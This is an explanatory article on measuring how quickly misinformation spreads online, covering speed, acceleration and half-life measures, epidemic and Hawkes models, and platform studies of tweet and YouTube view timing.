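# How fast misinformation spreads, and why its speed matters for risk assessment

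## What does it mean for false content to spread fast?

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. Social media platforms log the time of each post, view and share, so researchers can work out how many people saw a false post and when. The timing matters because corrections take time to publish. Suppose 100,000 people see one false post within an hour, and 100,000 people see another over a month. If a fact-checker needs a day to publish a correction, it will come too late for everyone who saw the first post, but in time for most of those who will see the second.

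"Fast" can mean that a post has gathered many views in a short time, that it is gathering them quickly now, or that it is gathering them more quickly than it was an hour ago. A post can be fast in one of these senses and slow in another.

### What counts as misinformation

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of misinformation. The US National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) cites a review of health research that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms. Some scholars use the word only for honest mistakes and call deliberate falsehoods disinformation. Others count only content that could do harm. The National Academies committee left both intent and harm out of its definition. It left out intent because intent is a property of a person rather than a claim, and because intent is hard to establish once many people have passed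 the claim on.

For claims about science, the committee's test is whether a claim conflicts with the weight of accepted evidence at the time. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the consensus on how the virus travels moved from surfaces to air within months, so a post's classification could change after most of its readers had seen it. Checking takes time even when the evidence is settled. *An Exploratory Study of COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter* (2020) notes that fact-checking sites need a few days to verify a claim, which ruled out spotting false tweets in real time. Most figures for the speed of false content therefore come from looking back at posts that somebody later judged false. Zeng and Brennen (2023), in *Misinformation*, argue that measuring the scale of the problem accurately depends on having a comparable definition. Measuring its speed does too, because two teams that sort posts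 differently can get different speeds from the same platform.

### How a post travels

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes three idealised ways for a post to reach people. In the subscription model, the post goes to the account's followers. In the network model, those followers can reshare it to their own followers, who can reshare it again. In the algorithmic model, software shows the post to people it predicts are likely to watch, like or comment on it, whether or not they follow anyone involved.

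Real platforms mix all of these. On Facebook's main feed in the United States, 49.6% of views between April and June 2026 came from friends, groups people had joined and accounts they followed, and 36.6% came from recommendations, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) explains that X's main feed also combines posts from followed accounts with posts that a recommendation model finds elsewhere. Lists of trending topics can also put a claim in front of people who have never shown any interest in the subject, as the National Academies point out.

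How a post reaches people affects when they see it. Followers see it when they happen to open the app. A reshare makes it available to a new audience all at once, so views can arrive in bursts. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020) follows one Facebook page post that had several bursts of views, some soon after publication and some a few days later, and links the changes in its view count to reshares. Recommendation can also widen an audience without any reshares.

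A cascade is an original post and all the reshares that descend from it. If Ana posts a claim, Ben reshares it from Ana, and Carla reshares it from Ben, the cascade contains three people. Its depth, the largest number of reshare steps between the original post and any later sharer, is two. Outsiders rarely see this chain. In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) explain that platforms typically credit every reshare to the original poster, so Carla would appear to have reshared directly from Ana, and researchers have to guess the missing links. When the team rebuilt more than 40,000 Twitter cascades of true and false news under different assumptions about those links, the cascades' shapes changed drastically.

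Measures of speed depend less than measures of depth on who gets credit for each reshare, because the number of reshares between noon and one o'clock is the same either way. But a count of reshares misses people who saw the post through a recommendation and did nothing. There are many such people. DeVerna and colleagues estimate that content from accounts the user does not follow makes up half or more of X's For You feed.

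The word "viral" causes some confusion because in network research it describes the shape of a cascade, not its pace. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains one measure, structural virality, as the average number of steps between people in a cascade. A head of state's post that huge numbers of followers reshare directly has low structural virality, but it may well be among the fastest on the platform that day.

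### Measures of size and measures of time

Impressions and reach both describe the size of an audience. Impressions are the number of times a platform has shown a piece of content, and reach is the number of different people who have seen it. The companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* gives the example of someone who sees the same post every morning for a week, which adds seven views but only one viewer. According to the guide, a post gets a view when it fills at least half the screen for a quarter of a second, which is hardly long enough to read a headline. Meta's count of people is an estimate of how many accounts saw the post.

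Reach is the better count when the concern is how many people a claim could have misled, and impressions are better when the concern is repeated exposure. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) criticised Facebook for ranking its top content by viewers alone, because that method doesn't distinguish a site that a user sees once in a quarter from one that the same user sees repeatedly.

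Neither count includes time. The most widely seen post in Meta's figures for the second quarter of 2026 had 38.9 million US viewers, but the published total doesn't show whether they saw it over one weekend or over three months. The other measures in the table below all take time into account.

| Measure | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many different people have seen the content so far? | Views linked to accounts, so that repeats drop out; usually only the platform has these |
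| Impressions | How many times has the platform shown it? | A view counter |
| Speed of spread | How many new views, shares or people is it gaining per hour? | Two timed readings of a counter |
| Acceleration | Is the speed rising or falling, and by how much? | Three timed readings, giving two successive speeds |
| Doubling time | How long does a growing count take to double? | Readings spaced more closely than the doubling itself |
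| Half-life | At what age has a post received half the views or shares it will get in a stated period? | The full history up to the end of that period |
| Time to a fixed audience | How long does it take to reach, say, 10,000 people? | Timed reach figures, including those for posts that never get there |
| Time to peak | When is the speed at its highest? | Speeds in equal intervals, over long enough to catch a late peak |

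Half-life and time to peak can be measured only in hindsight, because a post's total views for the month aren't known until the month is over, and a post that seems to have peaked may rise again. *Modeling Dynamics of Online Video Popularity* (2014) proves that a video's views either fall from the start or climb to a single peak and then fall, but only within a particular mathematical model. The Facebook post with several bursts did not follow this pattern, and neither did 33 videos in *Online Popularity under Promotion* (2017), which climbed more than 20 percentile points in the popularity ranking between their 90th and 120th days online.

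The average time to reach a fixed audience, such as 10,000 people, covers only the posts that reach it, and most never do. An analyst should report the share of posts that reached that audience as well as how long they took.

Published studies also use "speed" for quantities that are not directly comparable. The COVID-19 study divided a tweet's retweets by the number of days over which it collected them. *DISHONEST* (2024), a study of vaccine misinformation on Twitter, gave each user a speed, meant to capture how quickly that person moves through the social network. Its authors say that the measure's sensitivity to noise still needs study. To interpret a speed figure, readers need to know what the study measured and over what period.

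### Two posts with 700 views each

Suppose post A gains 100, 200 and 400 views in its first three hours, and post B gains 400, 200 and 100. For intervals of length *h*, the speed in interval *k* is the number of new views divided by *h*:

*v*ₖ = *n*ₖ / *h*

Acceleration is the change in speed from one interval to the next, again divided by *h*:

*a*ₖ = (*v*ₖ − *v*ₖ₋₁) / *h*

With one-hour intervals the arithmetic is simple.

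| Hour | A: speed (views per hour) | A: acceleration (views per hour, per hour) | A: total views | B: speed (views per hour) | B: acceleration (views per hour, per hour) | B: total views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 100 | 400 | – | 400 |
| 2 | 200 | +100 | 300 | 200 | −200 | 600 |
| 3 | 400 | +200 | 700 | 100 | −100 | 700 |

The first hour has no acceleration because there is no earlier hour to compare it with. After three hours each post has 700 views, an average of 233 per hour. An average over a post's whole life, like the retweets-per-day formula in the COVID-19 study, is therefore the same for both, even though post A is now gaining views four times as fast as post B. If A's hourly views doubled again, it would gain 800 in the fourth hour, and if B's halved again, it would gain 50. Neither is certain, but someone with time to check only one of these posts should check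 A.

A is not faster by all the remaining measures. If views arrive evenly within each hour, post B passes 400 views after one hour and A after two hours and 15 minutes, so B is faster by time to a fixed audience. B also has the shorter half-life over the three-hour period, at about 53 minutes compared with about two hours and eight minutes for A. A short half-life can mean a rapid start or a rapid loss of interest, and usually means some of both.

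Acceleration also depends on the size of the post. A post that goes from 10,000 views an hour to 10,100 has the same acceleration, +100, as post A in its second hour, though its hourly views grew by 1% and A's by 100%. Doubling time removes the effect of size. A's total went from 350 to 700 in roughly the last 53 minutes, while B's took more than two hours to do the same. Relative growth is better for comparing a small account with a celebrity, and the absolute figure is better for working out how many extra people are about to see something.

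### Why acceleration is noisy

If post A had 1, 2 and 4 views instead of 100, 200 and 400, the pattern would be the same, but it would be almost no evidence that its views were speeding up. Seven views that fall at random across three hours, at a constant underlying rate, can land in 2,187 equally likely ways. In 168 of them, or nearly 8%, each hour has more views than the hour before. About one steady post in 13 would therefore look as if it were speeding up.

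The general reason is that acceleration is a difference between two uncertain numbers. If views arrive independently of one another, a count with an expected value of *N* typically differs from *N* by about √*N*, and the error in the difference between two neighbouring counts is about the square root of their sum. That error is about √300, or 17 views, for a jump from 100 to 200 views, which is far smaller than the jump, but about √3, or 1.7 views, for a jump from 1 to 2, which is larger than the jump.

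Shorter intervals make this worse. If a post gets a steady 60 views per hour, its acceleration measured hour by hour will vary by about 11 views per hour, per hour, around the true value of zero. Measured every five minutes, it will vary by about 455, because each count is only about five views and the calculation scales the error up to an hourly figure. An analyst who wants to catch a post early therefore has to work with the least reliable numbers. Real data are even less reliable because views do not arrive independently. One reshare by a large account brings many views at once, and the ordinary morning rise in app use can make almost any post appear to accelerate.

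A rule that identifies fast spread by growth rate also needs a minimum count. *Viral content propagation in Online Social Networks* (2017) proposed treating a Reddit post as viral if its votes doubled at each of the first four checks after publication, a rule simple enough to run in real time. But growth from one vote to 16 meets a doubling rule just as well as growth from 1,000 to 16,000. Large spread is also very rare. In one Twitter dataset that the Knight First Amendment Institute cites, fewer than one tweet in 100,000 gathered 1,000 retweets. At that rate, a test that wrongly flags one in 13 of the posts that don't spread widely would produce almost nothing but false alarms. Smoothing over longer intervals reduces false alarms but delays detection.

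### The speed of a post and the speed of a narrative

So far the unit has been a single post, but false claims seldom stay in one. A narrative is one claim as it appears across many separate posts and wordings. The National Academies say it is still an open question whether to identify misinformation at the level of the claim or of the narrative. The choice can reverse the answer to whether false content spreads fast.

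A narrative can accelerate while every post that carries it slows down. Suppose one person posts a claim in the first hour, two more people post their own versions in the second, and four more do so in the third. Each version gains 400, 200 and 100 views in its first three hours, as post B did. The narrative gains 400 views in the first hour. In the second, it gains 200 from the original and 800 from the two new versions, for a total of 1,000. In the third, it gains 100 from the original, 400 from the two second-hour versions and 1,600 from the four newest, for a total of 2,100. A monitoring team that watches posts one at a time would see each post slowing and miss the narrative's acceleration.

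Narratives can also fade and return. Starbird, Caulfield and colleagues (2022) describe in *10 Factors That Shape a Rumor's Capacity for Online Virality* how election rumours reuse familiar elements, such as discarded ballots or pens that bleed through the paper, and how a rumour about a voting procedure in one place can resurface in another that uses the same one. Although each new post starts with zero views, part of its audience has heard the narrative before.

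Following narratives makes measurement harder, because someone must decide which posts make the same claim across paraphrases, images, videos and languages. One shortcut is to count words. *Bursty topic detection using acceleration and user influence*, a University of New Brunswick thesis, measures a topic's acceleration by the increase in appearances of its keywords over a short period. Keywords also appear in denials and corrections, so a surge in them may partly reflect debunking. Reach is even harder to measure. Impressions can be added up across posts, but a person who saw three versions of a claim should count only once, and identifying such people requires account-level data that platforms rarely release. When a narrative runs across several platforms, usually nobody holds the data needed to identify them.

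### Acceleration potential

The measures above describe how a claim has already spread, but anyone deciding which claim to check first wants to know how it is about to spread. There is no standard term for this, and "acceleration potential" has no settled definition in research on misinformation. The nearest published idea is the "potential virality" of a rumour, which Starbird and colleagues assess through ten factors, including uncertainty, emotional appeal, novelty and how easily people can join in. Their framework covers how far a rumour might travel as well as how fast, and it sets no time limit. *Online Popularity under Promotion* uses a similar phrase, "viral potential", in forecasting the popularity of online videos.

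Here, acceleration potential means how likely content is to gain speed, and by how much, before anyone can respond. A response is a correction, a label, a limit on distribution or a removal, and response time runs from the post's publication to the response. Let *G* be the highest speed the content reaches between now and the response, minus its speed now. Acceleration potential consists of the chance that *G* is larger than random fluctuation would produce, and the likely size of *G* if it is. It is better to keep these separate than to multiply them, because a single average score would hide the difference between a 5% chance of gaining 20,000 views per hour and a 90% chance of gaining 500, which call for different preparations.

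Measured acceleration is evidence of acceleration potential, but the two can differ. A false notice posted a minute ago that polling stations will close early has no measurable acceleration but may have high potential. Post A might already have reached nearly everyone who cares about its subject, in which case its acceleration of +200 will soon disappear. A post that gets a steady 50,000 views per hour, with no prospect of a higher rate, has huge reach but no acceleration potential, which is one reason to assess potential alongside reach and never in place of it.

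The clause about responding also means that acceleration potential depends on the response as well as the content. The same false post has less acceleration potential where moderators act within ten minutes than where a correction takes two days. Anyone estimating it therefore has to specify what response they assume and whether the estimate applies to a post or a narrative.

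## How do models represent the speed of spread?

To work out how a claim's speed might change, researchers model how many new sharers each sharer brings in, and how soon. Epidemic models count the people sharing a claim at any moment, while self-exciting models track the time of each share. In both, how far a claim spreads depends mostly on the number of new sharers each sharer brings in, but its speed also depends on the delays between shares.

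### The epidemic model

The standard epidemic model sorts a population of *N* people into three groups. For an online claim, *S* people have not shared it but could, *I* people are sharing it now, and *R* people have shared it and stopped. Epidemiologists call these groups susceptible, infected and recovered, which gives the model its name, SIR. Three equations describe how people move from one group to the next:

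d*S*/d*t* = −*βSI*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = *βSI*/*N* − *γI*

d*R*/d*t* = *γI*

Here *β* is the number of people per hour that one active sharer would recruit if everyone else were still susceptible. As the claim spreads, more of a sharer's contacts have already passed it on, so the equations multiply *β* by *S*/*N*, the fraction of people still susceptible. Sharers stop at the rate *γ*, so each stays active for 1/*γ* hours on average. Multiplying *β* by 1/*γ* gives the reproduction number, *R*₀ = *β*/*γ*, the average number of people each early sharer recruits.

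Early on, *S*/*N* is close to 1, so the second equation simplifies to d*I*/d*t* ≈ (*β* − *γ*)*I*. The number of active sharers then grows exponentially at the rate *β* − *γ* and doubles every ln 2/(*β* − *γ*) hours. Growth slows as susceptible people become scarcer. Active sharing peaks when *S*/*N* falls to 1/*R*₀, because each sharer then produces only one more, and declines after that.

The final size comes from dividing the first equation by the third. Time cancels, leaving d*S*/d*R* = −*R*₀*S*/*N*. If *z* is the fraction of the population that ever shares the claim, and only a handful of people share it at the start, the solution is

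*z* = 1 − exp(−*R*₀*z*)

Only *R*₀ appears in this equation. Doubling both *β* and *γ* halves the doubling time and leaves the final size unchanged.

Two hypothetical claims each start with one sharer in a population of one million. Both have a reproduction number of 2, but everything happens ten times faster for one than for the other.

| | Fast claim | Slow claim |
|---|---|---|
| *β* | 2 per hour | 0.2 per hour |
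| *γ* | 1 per hour | 0.1 per hour |
| Reproduction number | 2 | 2 |
| Early doubling time | 42 minutes | 6.9 hours |
| People who have shared it after 12 hours | about 220,000 | about 6 |
| Time of peak sharing | about 14 hours | about 5.7 days |
| Population sharing it at the peak | 15% | 15% |
| Population that ever shares it | 80% | 80% |

An assessment based only on final size would score the two claims the same, although after 12 hours one has barely spread beyond its author's circle and the other has spread to more than a fifth of the population. The model has no group for people who see a claim but don't share it, so its 80% counts only sharers. Reach, which usually includes everyone who sees a claim, would be larger.

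Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about diseases. *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* calls the reproduction number "strength" and the exponential growth rate "speed", and argues that researchers have paid too much attention to strength. *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* explains that the two are linked by the generation interval, the delay between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. For a claim, the equivalent delay is between a share and the shares it prompts.

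Two claims with the same reproduction number and average delay can still spread at different speeds. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* (2026) gives the formula *R*₀ = exp(*rT*) for the case where every delay has the same length *T*, with *r* as the growth rate. If the reproduction number is 2 and every delay is exactly one hour, the doubling time is one hour. The fast claim above has the same reproduction number and average delay but doubles in 42 minutes, because delays in the SIR model vary and the shortest ones contribute to growth early.

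### Self-exciting models

SIR curves are smooth, and real sharing comes in bursts. The usual model for bursts is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes proposed in 1971. Each share temporarily raises the rate of later shares:

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *φ*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

The rate of new shares at time *t* is *λ*(*t*). Some shares come from outside at the background rate *μ*, for example when somebody brings the claim over from another website. Each earlier share, made at time *t*ᵢ, also adds to the rate. The delay kernel *φ* sets how much it adds and how that influence fades.

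The total area under the kernel is the branching number, *n*, the average number of further shares that each share directly causes. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) shows how *n* determines the expected total number of posts. One original post leads to *n* reshares on average, those lead to *n*² more, then *n*³, and so on. If *n* is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is 1/(1 − *n*). A branching number of 0.9 gives a total of 10 posts and 0.95 gives 20, so an increase of less than 6% in the branching number doubles the total. If *n* is above 1, the expected total has no limit unless there are no people left to share the post.

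When posts keep arriving from outside, the branching number *n* also shows what share of all posts are echoes rather than new input. *Say, Echo, Do* (2026), which applies the model to news articles about financial assets, proves that the long-run fraction of articles that echo earlier ones equals *n*, so nine in ten are echoes when *n* is 0.9.

None of this depends on how quickly people reshare, which the model represents only through the shape of the kernel. If the influence of a share fades exponentially, with an average delay of 1/*θ* between a share and the reshares it causes, the expected number of reshares by time *t* is *n*/(1 − *n*) × [1 − exp(−(1 − *n*)*θt*)].

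| Branching number | Average delay | Expected total, with the original | Expected reshares in the first hour | Time to half the expected reshares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 minutes | 10 | 4.1 | 69 minutes |
| 0.95 | 10 minutes | 20 | 4.9 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| 0.9 | 10 hours | 10 | 0.09 | 69 hours |

The first and last rows have equal totals but very different speeds, like the two epidemic claims. In the first two rows, the post that will average 20 is ahead of the post that will average 10 by less than one reshare after an hour, which is well within random variation. This is one reason why forecasting a single cascade is hard.

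With this kernel and a branching number below 1, the expected rate at which a post is reshared falls from the start. The post can accelerate only if it gets a lucky run of early reshares, a large account shares it, or new posts come from outside. An estimate of acceleration potential therefore needs information about these possibilities as well as an average branching number.

Epidemic and Hawkes models are closely related. *SIR-Hawkes* (Rizoiu, Mishra and colleagues, 2017) added a population limit to the Hawkes process by multiplying its rate by the fraction of people who have not yet acted. The paper proved that, with an exponential kernel and no outside posts, the resulting rate equals the average rate of new infections in a random version of SIR, with *θ* = *γ* and a branching number of *β*/*γ*. The fast claim therefore corresponds to a Hawkes process with a branching number of 2 and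 an average delay of one hour.

The same team calculated the distribution of final sizes and found two peaks, a larger one near zero and a smaller one at a large size. Cascades headed for either peak look the same at the start. A claim that starts with one sharer has a 1/*R*₀ chance of dying out early, which is 50% in the random version of the example above. The 80% applies only to claims that take off.

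### Estimates from real data

Published reproduction numbers for online information vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *The COVID-19 social media infodemic* (Cinelli et al., 2020) treated a person's first post or comment about COVID-19 as an infection. The study collected about 1.3 million posts and 7.5 million comments from five platforms over 45 days in early 2020. It then fitted an SIR model and a simpler growth curve to the rising number of people who had posted or commented.

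| Platform | Reproduction number, SIR | Reproduction number, growth curve |
|---|---|---|
| Gab | 2.2–2.5 | 1.42–1.52 |
| Reddit | 2.4–2.8 | 1.44–1.51 |
| YouTube | 3.2–3.5 | 1.56–1.70 |
| Twitter | 4.0–5.1 | 1.65–2.06 |
| Instagram | 110–160 | 2.02–2.64 |

These figures cover all discussion of COVID-19, true and false. For Twitter, the choice of model changes the estimate by more than a factor of two, far more than the statistical uncertainty within either model. The Instagram figure is unrealistically high, as Cinelli and colleagues acknowledge. The number of people posting there jumped suddenly, and a smooth epidemic curve can fit a jump only with a very large reproduction number.

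In *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread*, Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026) modelled misinformation specifically. Their main dataset, FibVID, has about 360,000 tweets from March to July 2020. With constant rates, they estimated *β* at 0.204 and *γ* at 0.139 per day. Those values imply a reproduction number of 1.47, an early doubling time of 10.7 days and a typical sharer who stays active for a week. They also imply a final size of 56%, which matches the share of users who end up in the model's recovered group. These rates describe the spread of a topic over several months, through many claims and posts, so the 10.7-day doubling time does not apply to a single false tweet.

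The team then let *β* change from day to day with the emotional tone of posts, their likes and retweets, and their word count. The typical error (root mean square) fell 5.5%, from 906 to 856, and the modelled peak moved from day 150 to day 160. The improvement is modest, given that adding three inputs usually improves a model's fit to the data used to build it. The dataset covers at most 153 days, so if the model's first day is the first day of data, the revised peak falls after the data end.

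The fitted effects are even harder to interpret. Taken literally, a rise of one standard deviation in word count would lower *β* by about 64 per day from a starting level near 0.2, giving an impossible negative recruitment rate. Sikosana and colleagues caution against reading much into the sizes of these coefficients, and they did not run the robustness checks they proposed. Their results for two other datasets show how much the curve can vary. In MC-Fake, a collection of news rumours, active sharing peaked at 38% of users around day 45, which in a constant-rate SIR model would require a reproduction number of about 3.7. In Monant, a collection of health forum discussions, active sharing peaked at 3% around day 80.

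A reproduction number can also change over time. *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (Han, Turrini and colleagues, 2025) estimated a separate number for each one-month window between March 2020 and February 2023, using 113.7 million English-language retweets about COVID-19. It classified about 37% of the retweets as factual, 8% as misleading and 55% as uncertain, based on the websites they linked to. "Misleading" therefore means that a retweet linked to a low-credibility source.

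Han and colleagues wanted to explain growth in followers. For each window, they tried reproduction numbers from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.05, used the final-size equation to calculate how many users the information would reach, and assumed that a fixed fraction of those users' followers would start following the accounts spreading it. The simulations reproduced a shift around mid-2021, when accounts that shared misleading content began to gain followers faster than accounts that shared factual content, but consistently underestimated growth for the uncertain group. The estimated reproduction numbers rose from early 2022, although public interest was probably falling. Han and colleagues attribute this rise to a weaker link between COVID-19 retweets and follower growth.

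The team gave factual, misleading and uncertain content the same reproduction number in each window, so that any difference in simulated follower growth had to come from the retweet networks. The study is therefore not evidence that misinformation has a higher reproduction number. The estimates also do not measure speed within a month, because the final-size equation does not include time.

Hawkes models represent the speed of an individual story more closely. *Modeling the spread of fake news on Twitter* (Murayama, Wakamiya et al., 2020) fitted such a model to six false stories from the United States in 2019 and 19 from Japan after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. The model's kernel, which describes how long followers take to react to a post, has a long tail. About a fifth of a follower's potential reactions come within five minutes, and about another fifth come more than a day later. The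 model multiplies this kernel by terms for the daily rhythm of activity and the decay of interest.

The median decay constant was 35 hours for the US stories and 40 hours for the Japanese ones, so a story's ability to prompt reshares halved roughly every 24 to 28 hours. These figures may be too high because the researchers kept only stories with more than 300 posts and more than 36 hours of data, and did not let the fitted decay constant fall below 12 hours. A rumour that died out in one evening would therefore have been excluded or assigned too long a decay constant.

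### Where the assumptions fail

In an SIR model, every person is equally likely to meet every other. On a real network, a claim can run out of new people to reach in one community while most of the platform never sees it, so a high early growth rate can lead to an overestimate of its final reach. Han and colleagues partly address this by limiting each simulation to users connected to the spreaders in the retweet network. However, they choose at random which of those users are reached, so they still assume even mixing within that smaller group.

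People also differ in how readily they share, and their past sharing can change this. Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions*, tracked 15 conspiracy narratives in 7.6 million tweets by 7,416 X users. Immediately after first endorsing one narrative, users endorsed another at nearly 20 times the rate of users who had endorsed none. The rate stayed elevated for about 17 days after the first endorsement and 38 days after the seventh.

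A model that simulates one claim at a time would leave out this effect and underestimate how quickly a new claim spreads in an audience that has already accepted a similar one. The factor of 20 may not apply to ordinary users, because the researchers found their sample through two hashtags that called the pandemic a hoax. Part of that factor could also reflect events that prompted several endorsements at once. Still, only one of the simulations they compared reproduced both the timing and the order of endorsements, and in that simulation accepting a narrative made similar ones easier to accept.

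A single-wave model doesn't fit any claim that returns or any post with several bursts, like the Facebook post described earlier. Murayama and colleagues modeled two waves, one as the story spreads and another as people share the news that it is false. When they used the first half of each story's history to predict the second half, the mean error was 32% lower for the US stories and 42% lower for the Japanese ones than with a one-wave version, which tended to predict too many later posts.

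The median time from the original post to the changeover was 32 hours in the US data and 37 hours in the Japanese data. Murayama and colleagues call this the correction time, but they inferred it from the pattern of posting, and their procedure always places it between 10% and 90% of the way through the observed period. The wording of the posts is better evidence of correction, since expressions such as "false rumour" were most frequent close to the inferred time for two of the Japanese stories.

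Other Hawkes models separate the sources of a surge. *Quantifying the Influence of User Behaviors on the Dissemination of Fake News* (Jiang and Porter, 2023) models tweets that support a false story separately from tweets that don't, and lets each kind prompt more of the other. The model can therefore distinguish a wave of denials from a wave of support, which a keyword count cannot do. *Stochastics of News Article Propagation* (2026) uses two timescales to separate the initial push of a news event from later amplification, but its daily article counts are too coarse to show the first few hours. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026), a survey, suggests detecting coordinated seeding by separating background posts from posts triggered by earlier ones.

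Large broadcasters are another problem for these models, because SIR gives everyone the same *β*. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 sharers produce 0.4 further sharers on average, and the other, a celebrity, produces 500. The average branching number is 0.9 and the expected total is 10 posts. But a cascade averages fewer than two posts if no celebrity joins it and gains about 500 in a single step if one does, so the expected total describes neither case. Rizoiu and colleagues' tutorial addresses this with a "marked" Hawkes process, in which a share by an account with more followers raises the later sharing rate by more. *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media* (2022) uses a mixture of such processes to classify rumours as true or false. Murayama's team also weighted posts by followers, but only in the US data, because the Japanese data had no follower counts.

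Follower counts are less useful for predicting a post's reach when a recommender system chooses who sees it. The SIR equations and the basic Hawkes process have no term for a recommender that responds to early engagement by showing a post to people who don't follow anyone sharing it. When researchers fit these models to reshares alone, they attribute the resulting growth to the people who shared the post or to the background rate. The estimates may describe past spread well but become inaccurate when the platform changes its ranking system.

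Simulations of individual users can include a recommender system. In *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (2025), ranking by popularity produced the highest sustained share of misinformed users and recommended the most false content. The simulation shows how early popularity can lead to more popularity, but it can't show that real recommenders favour falsehood, because its designers set misinformation to be more engaging than ordinary news.

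### Distortion and correction

All these models treat a claim as fixed while it travels. *Misinformation Dynamics in Social Networks* (Murugan, 2025) instead models how accurate each person's version of a message is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares how quickly distortion and correction act. People in the model communicate through group chats, broadcast channels and private conversations, much like those on WhatsApp. In a group of *m* people, versions converge on the group's average in a time proportional to 1/(*mD*₂), where *D*₂ is the strength of influence within the group. A group of 50 therefore converges five times as fast as a group of 10. Broadcasts act over a time of about 1/*D*₃, where *D*₃ is their strength. Private conversations are slowest, because the time they need rises with the square of the distance a correction has to travel.

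Murugan concludes that private fact-checking arrives too late once a distorted message has entered large groups, and recommends smaller groups or wider access to trusted broadcasters. The argument is plausible, but Murugan fitted no data, and the order of the three timescales depends on the values chosen for the strengths. The paper's word "collapse" also overstates the damage that group discussion does in the equations. If nine members have a fully accurate version and one has a completely false one, the group converges on an accuracy of 0.9. Nine people become slightly less accurate and one becomes much more accurate, while the average changes only through forgetting. Broadcasts help in this model because Murugan assumes that broadcasters are accurate. If a broadcaster is the source of the false claim, the error spreads at the speed of the broadcast under the same equations.

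## What do platform data show about the first minutes and hours?

Models of spread need data on how soon posts are viewed, which outsiders can rarely measure. Twitter (now X) gave them a way to do so in December 2022, when it began showing a view count on every tweet. The count is only a running total, so for *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) checked the same tweets' counts repeatedly to work out when the views occurred.

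### Ordinary tweets peak within two minutes

On January 6, 2023, the team picked ten random minutes between 9:00 and 20:00 UTC and collected every original tweet from the 42nd second of each, 22,144 in all. They first recorded the tweets' view counts about ten seconds later and repeated the reading 98 times over roughly half an hour. On average, the viewing rate peaked 72 seconds after posting and then fell steeply. The 72-second figure is approximate because each round of readings took about 19 seconds.

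To measure half-life, the time a tweet takes to get half of its 24-hour views, researchers followed about 5,000 tweets for 11 hours, with 1,000 readings, and checked the totals at 24 hours. The median half-life was 79.5 minutes. The mean was higher, at 131.6 minutes, because a minority took much longer, including just under 4% that took more than 11 hours.

After half an hour, the median view count for these tweets was seven, 15.6% had no views, and only about 0.5% had more than 1,000. Pfeffer and colleagues gave every tweet with at least one view the same weight when calculating the peak, so a tweet with 40,000 views affects the result no more than a tweet with one. The 72-second figure therefore describes an ordinary tweet, and we can infer little from it about the rare one that spreads widely.

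The team found two types of curve among the 2,723 tweets with more than 50 views. A sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve rises quickly and then levels off. A logarithmic curve keeps rising, but ever more slowly. With *a* and *b* as fitted constants, the share of views by age *t* is:

Sigmoid: 1/(1 + *b*e^(−*at*)) − 1/(1 + *b*)

Logarithmic: *b* × ln(*at* + 1)/ln(*a* + 1)

A sigmoid tweet can gain views at an increasing rate at first, while a logarithmic tweet slows from the start. Once a logarithmic tweet is more than a few minutes old, the rate at which it gains views is roughly inversely proportional to its age, so it gains about as many views between 10 and 100 minutes as between 100 and 1,000. After 24 hours, logarithmic tweets had 29% more views on average than sigmoid tweets. Pfeffer and colleagues assume that sigmoid tweets stay in one part of the network and get few retweets, but they did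 not test this.

The logarithmic curve fits the typical tweet fairly well. A curve that reaches half of the day's views at 79.5 minutes reaches 29% at 20 minutes. In the data, the median tweet's views grew by a factor of 3.75 between 20 minutes and 24 hours, so about 27% of the day's views came in the first 20 minutes.

Pfeffer and colleagues also conclude that about 95% of tweets get no relevant number of views after 24 hours, but their figures are less clear-cut. Between the first and third days, views did not increase for 30% of tweets, rose by up to 10% for 36%, rose by between 10% and 50% for 29%, and rose by more than 50% for 5.5%. Half-lives measured over three days would therefore be somewhat longer.

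The study is best used as a historical baseline because it covers one Friday, before several years of changes to the platform's ranking system. The team dropped 459 tweets from the first sample because they were not available at every reading. The team also did not analyse any text, so the results cannot be used to separate false tweets from true ones.

*Attentional DoS* (2026) examined accounts on X that repeatedly repost the same content and found that their audience arrives in the first few hours. Extra repeats did not increase the final number of readers. Cascades with several sources and high reach lasted longer. They pulled ahead of comparable cascades after three hours, and after a day they were gaining new participants roughly two to three times as fast.

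A claim can also circulate for much longer than any single post about it. *From News Source Sharers to Post Viewers* (2024) measured the time between the first and last X posts about a news item. The average was 61 days for false items and two days for true ones. One late post can lengthen this span, and false items were more likely to have one because they had about nine times as many posts.

### Why YouTube videos take longer

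*Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer, 2025) applied the same 24-hour measure to 48,406 videos from 75 countries. The median half-life was six hours and the mean was 7.3 hours. In a separate sample, checked about every five minutes, the median was 5.6 hours for US channels and 5.9 hours for German channels. The gap between YouTube and Twitter is partly due to the accounts sampled, because the YouTube study used prominent news channels and the Twitter study took tweets from anyone.

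Views of some YouTube videos followed sigmoid or logarithmic curves, like the tweets. Other videos gained views at a steady rate, or in sudden steps separated by flat periods. Sargsyan and colleagues suggest that the steps may come from developing stories or from artificially inflated view counts.

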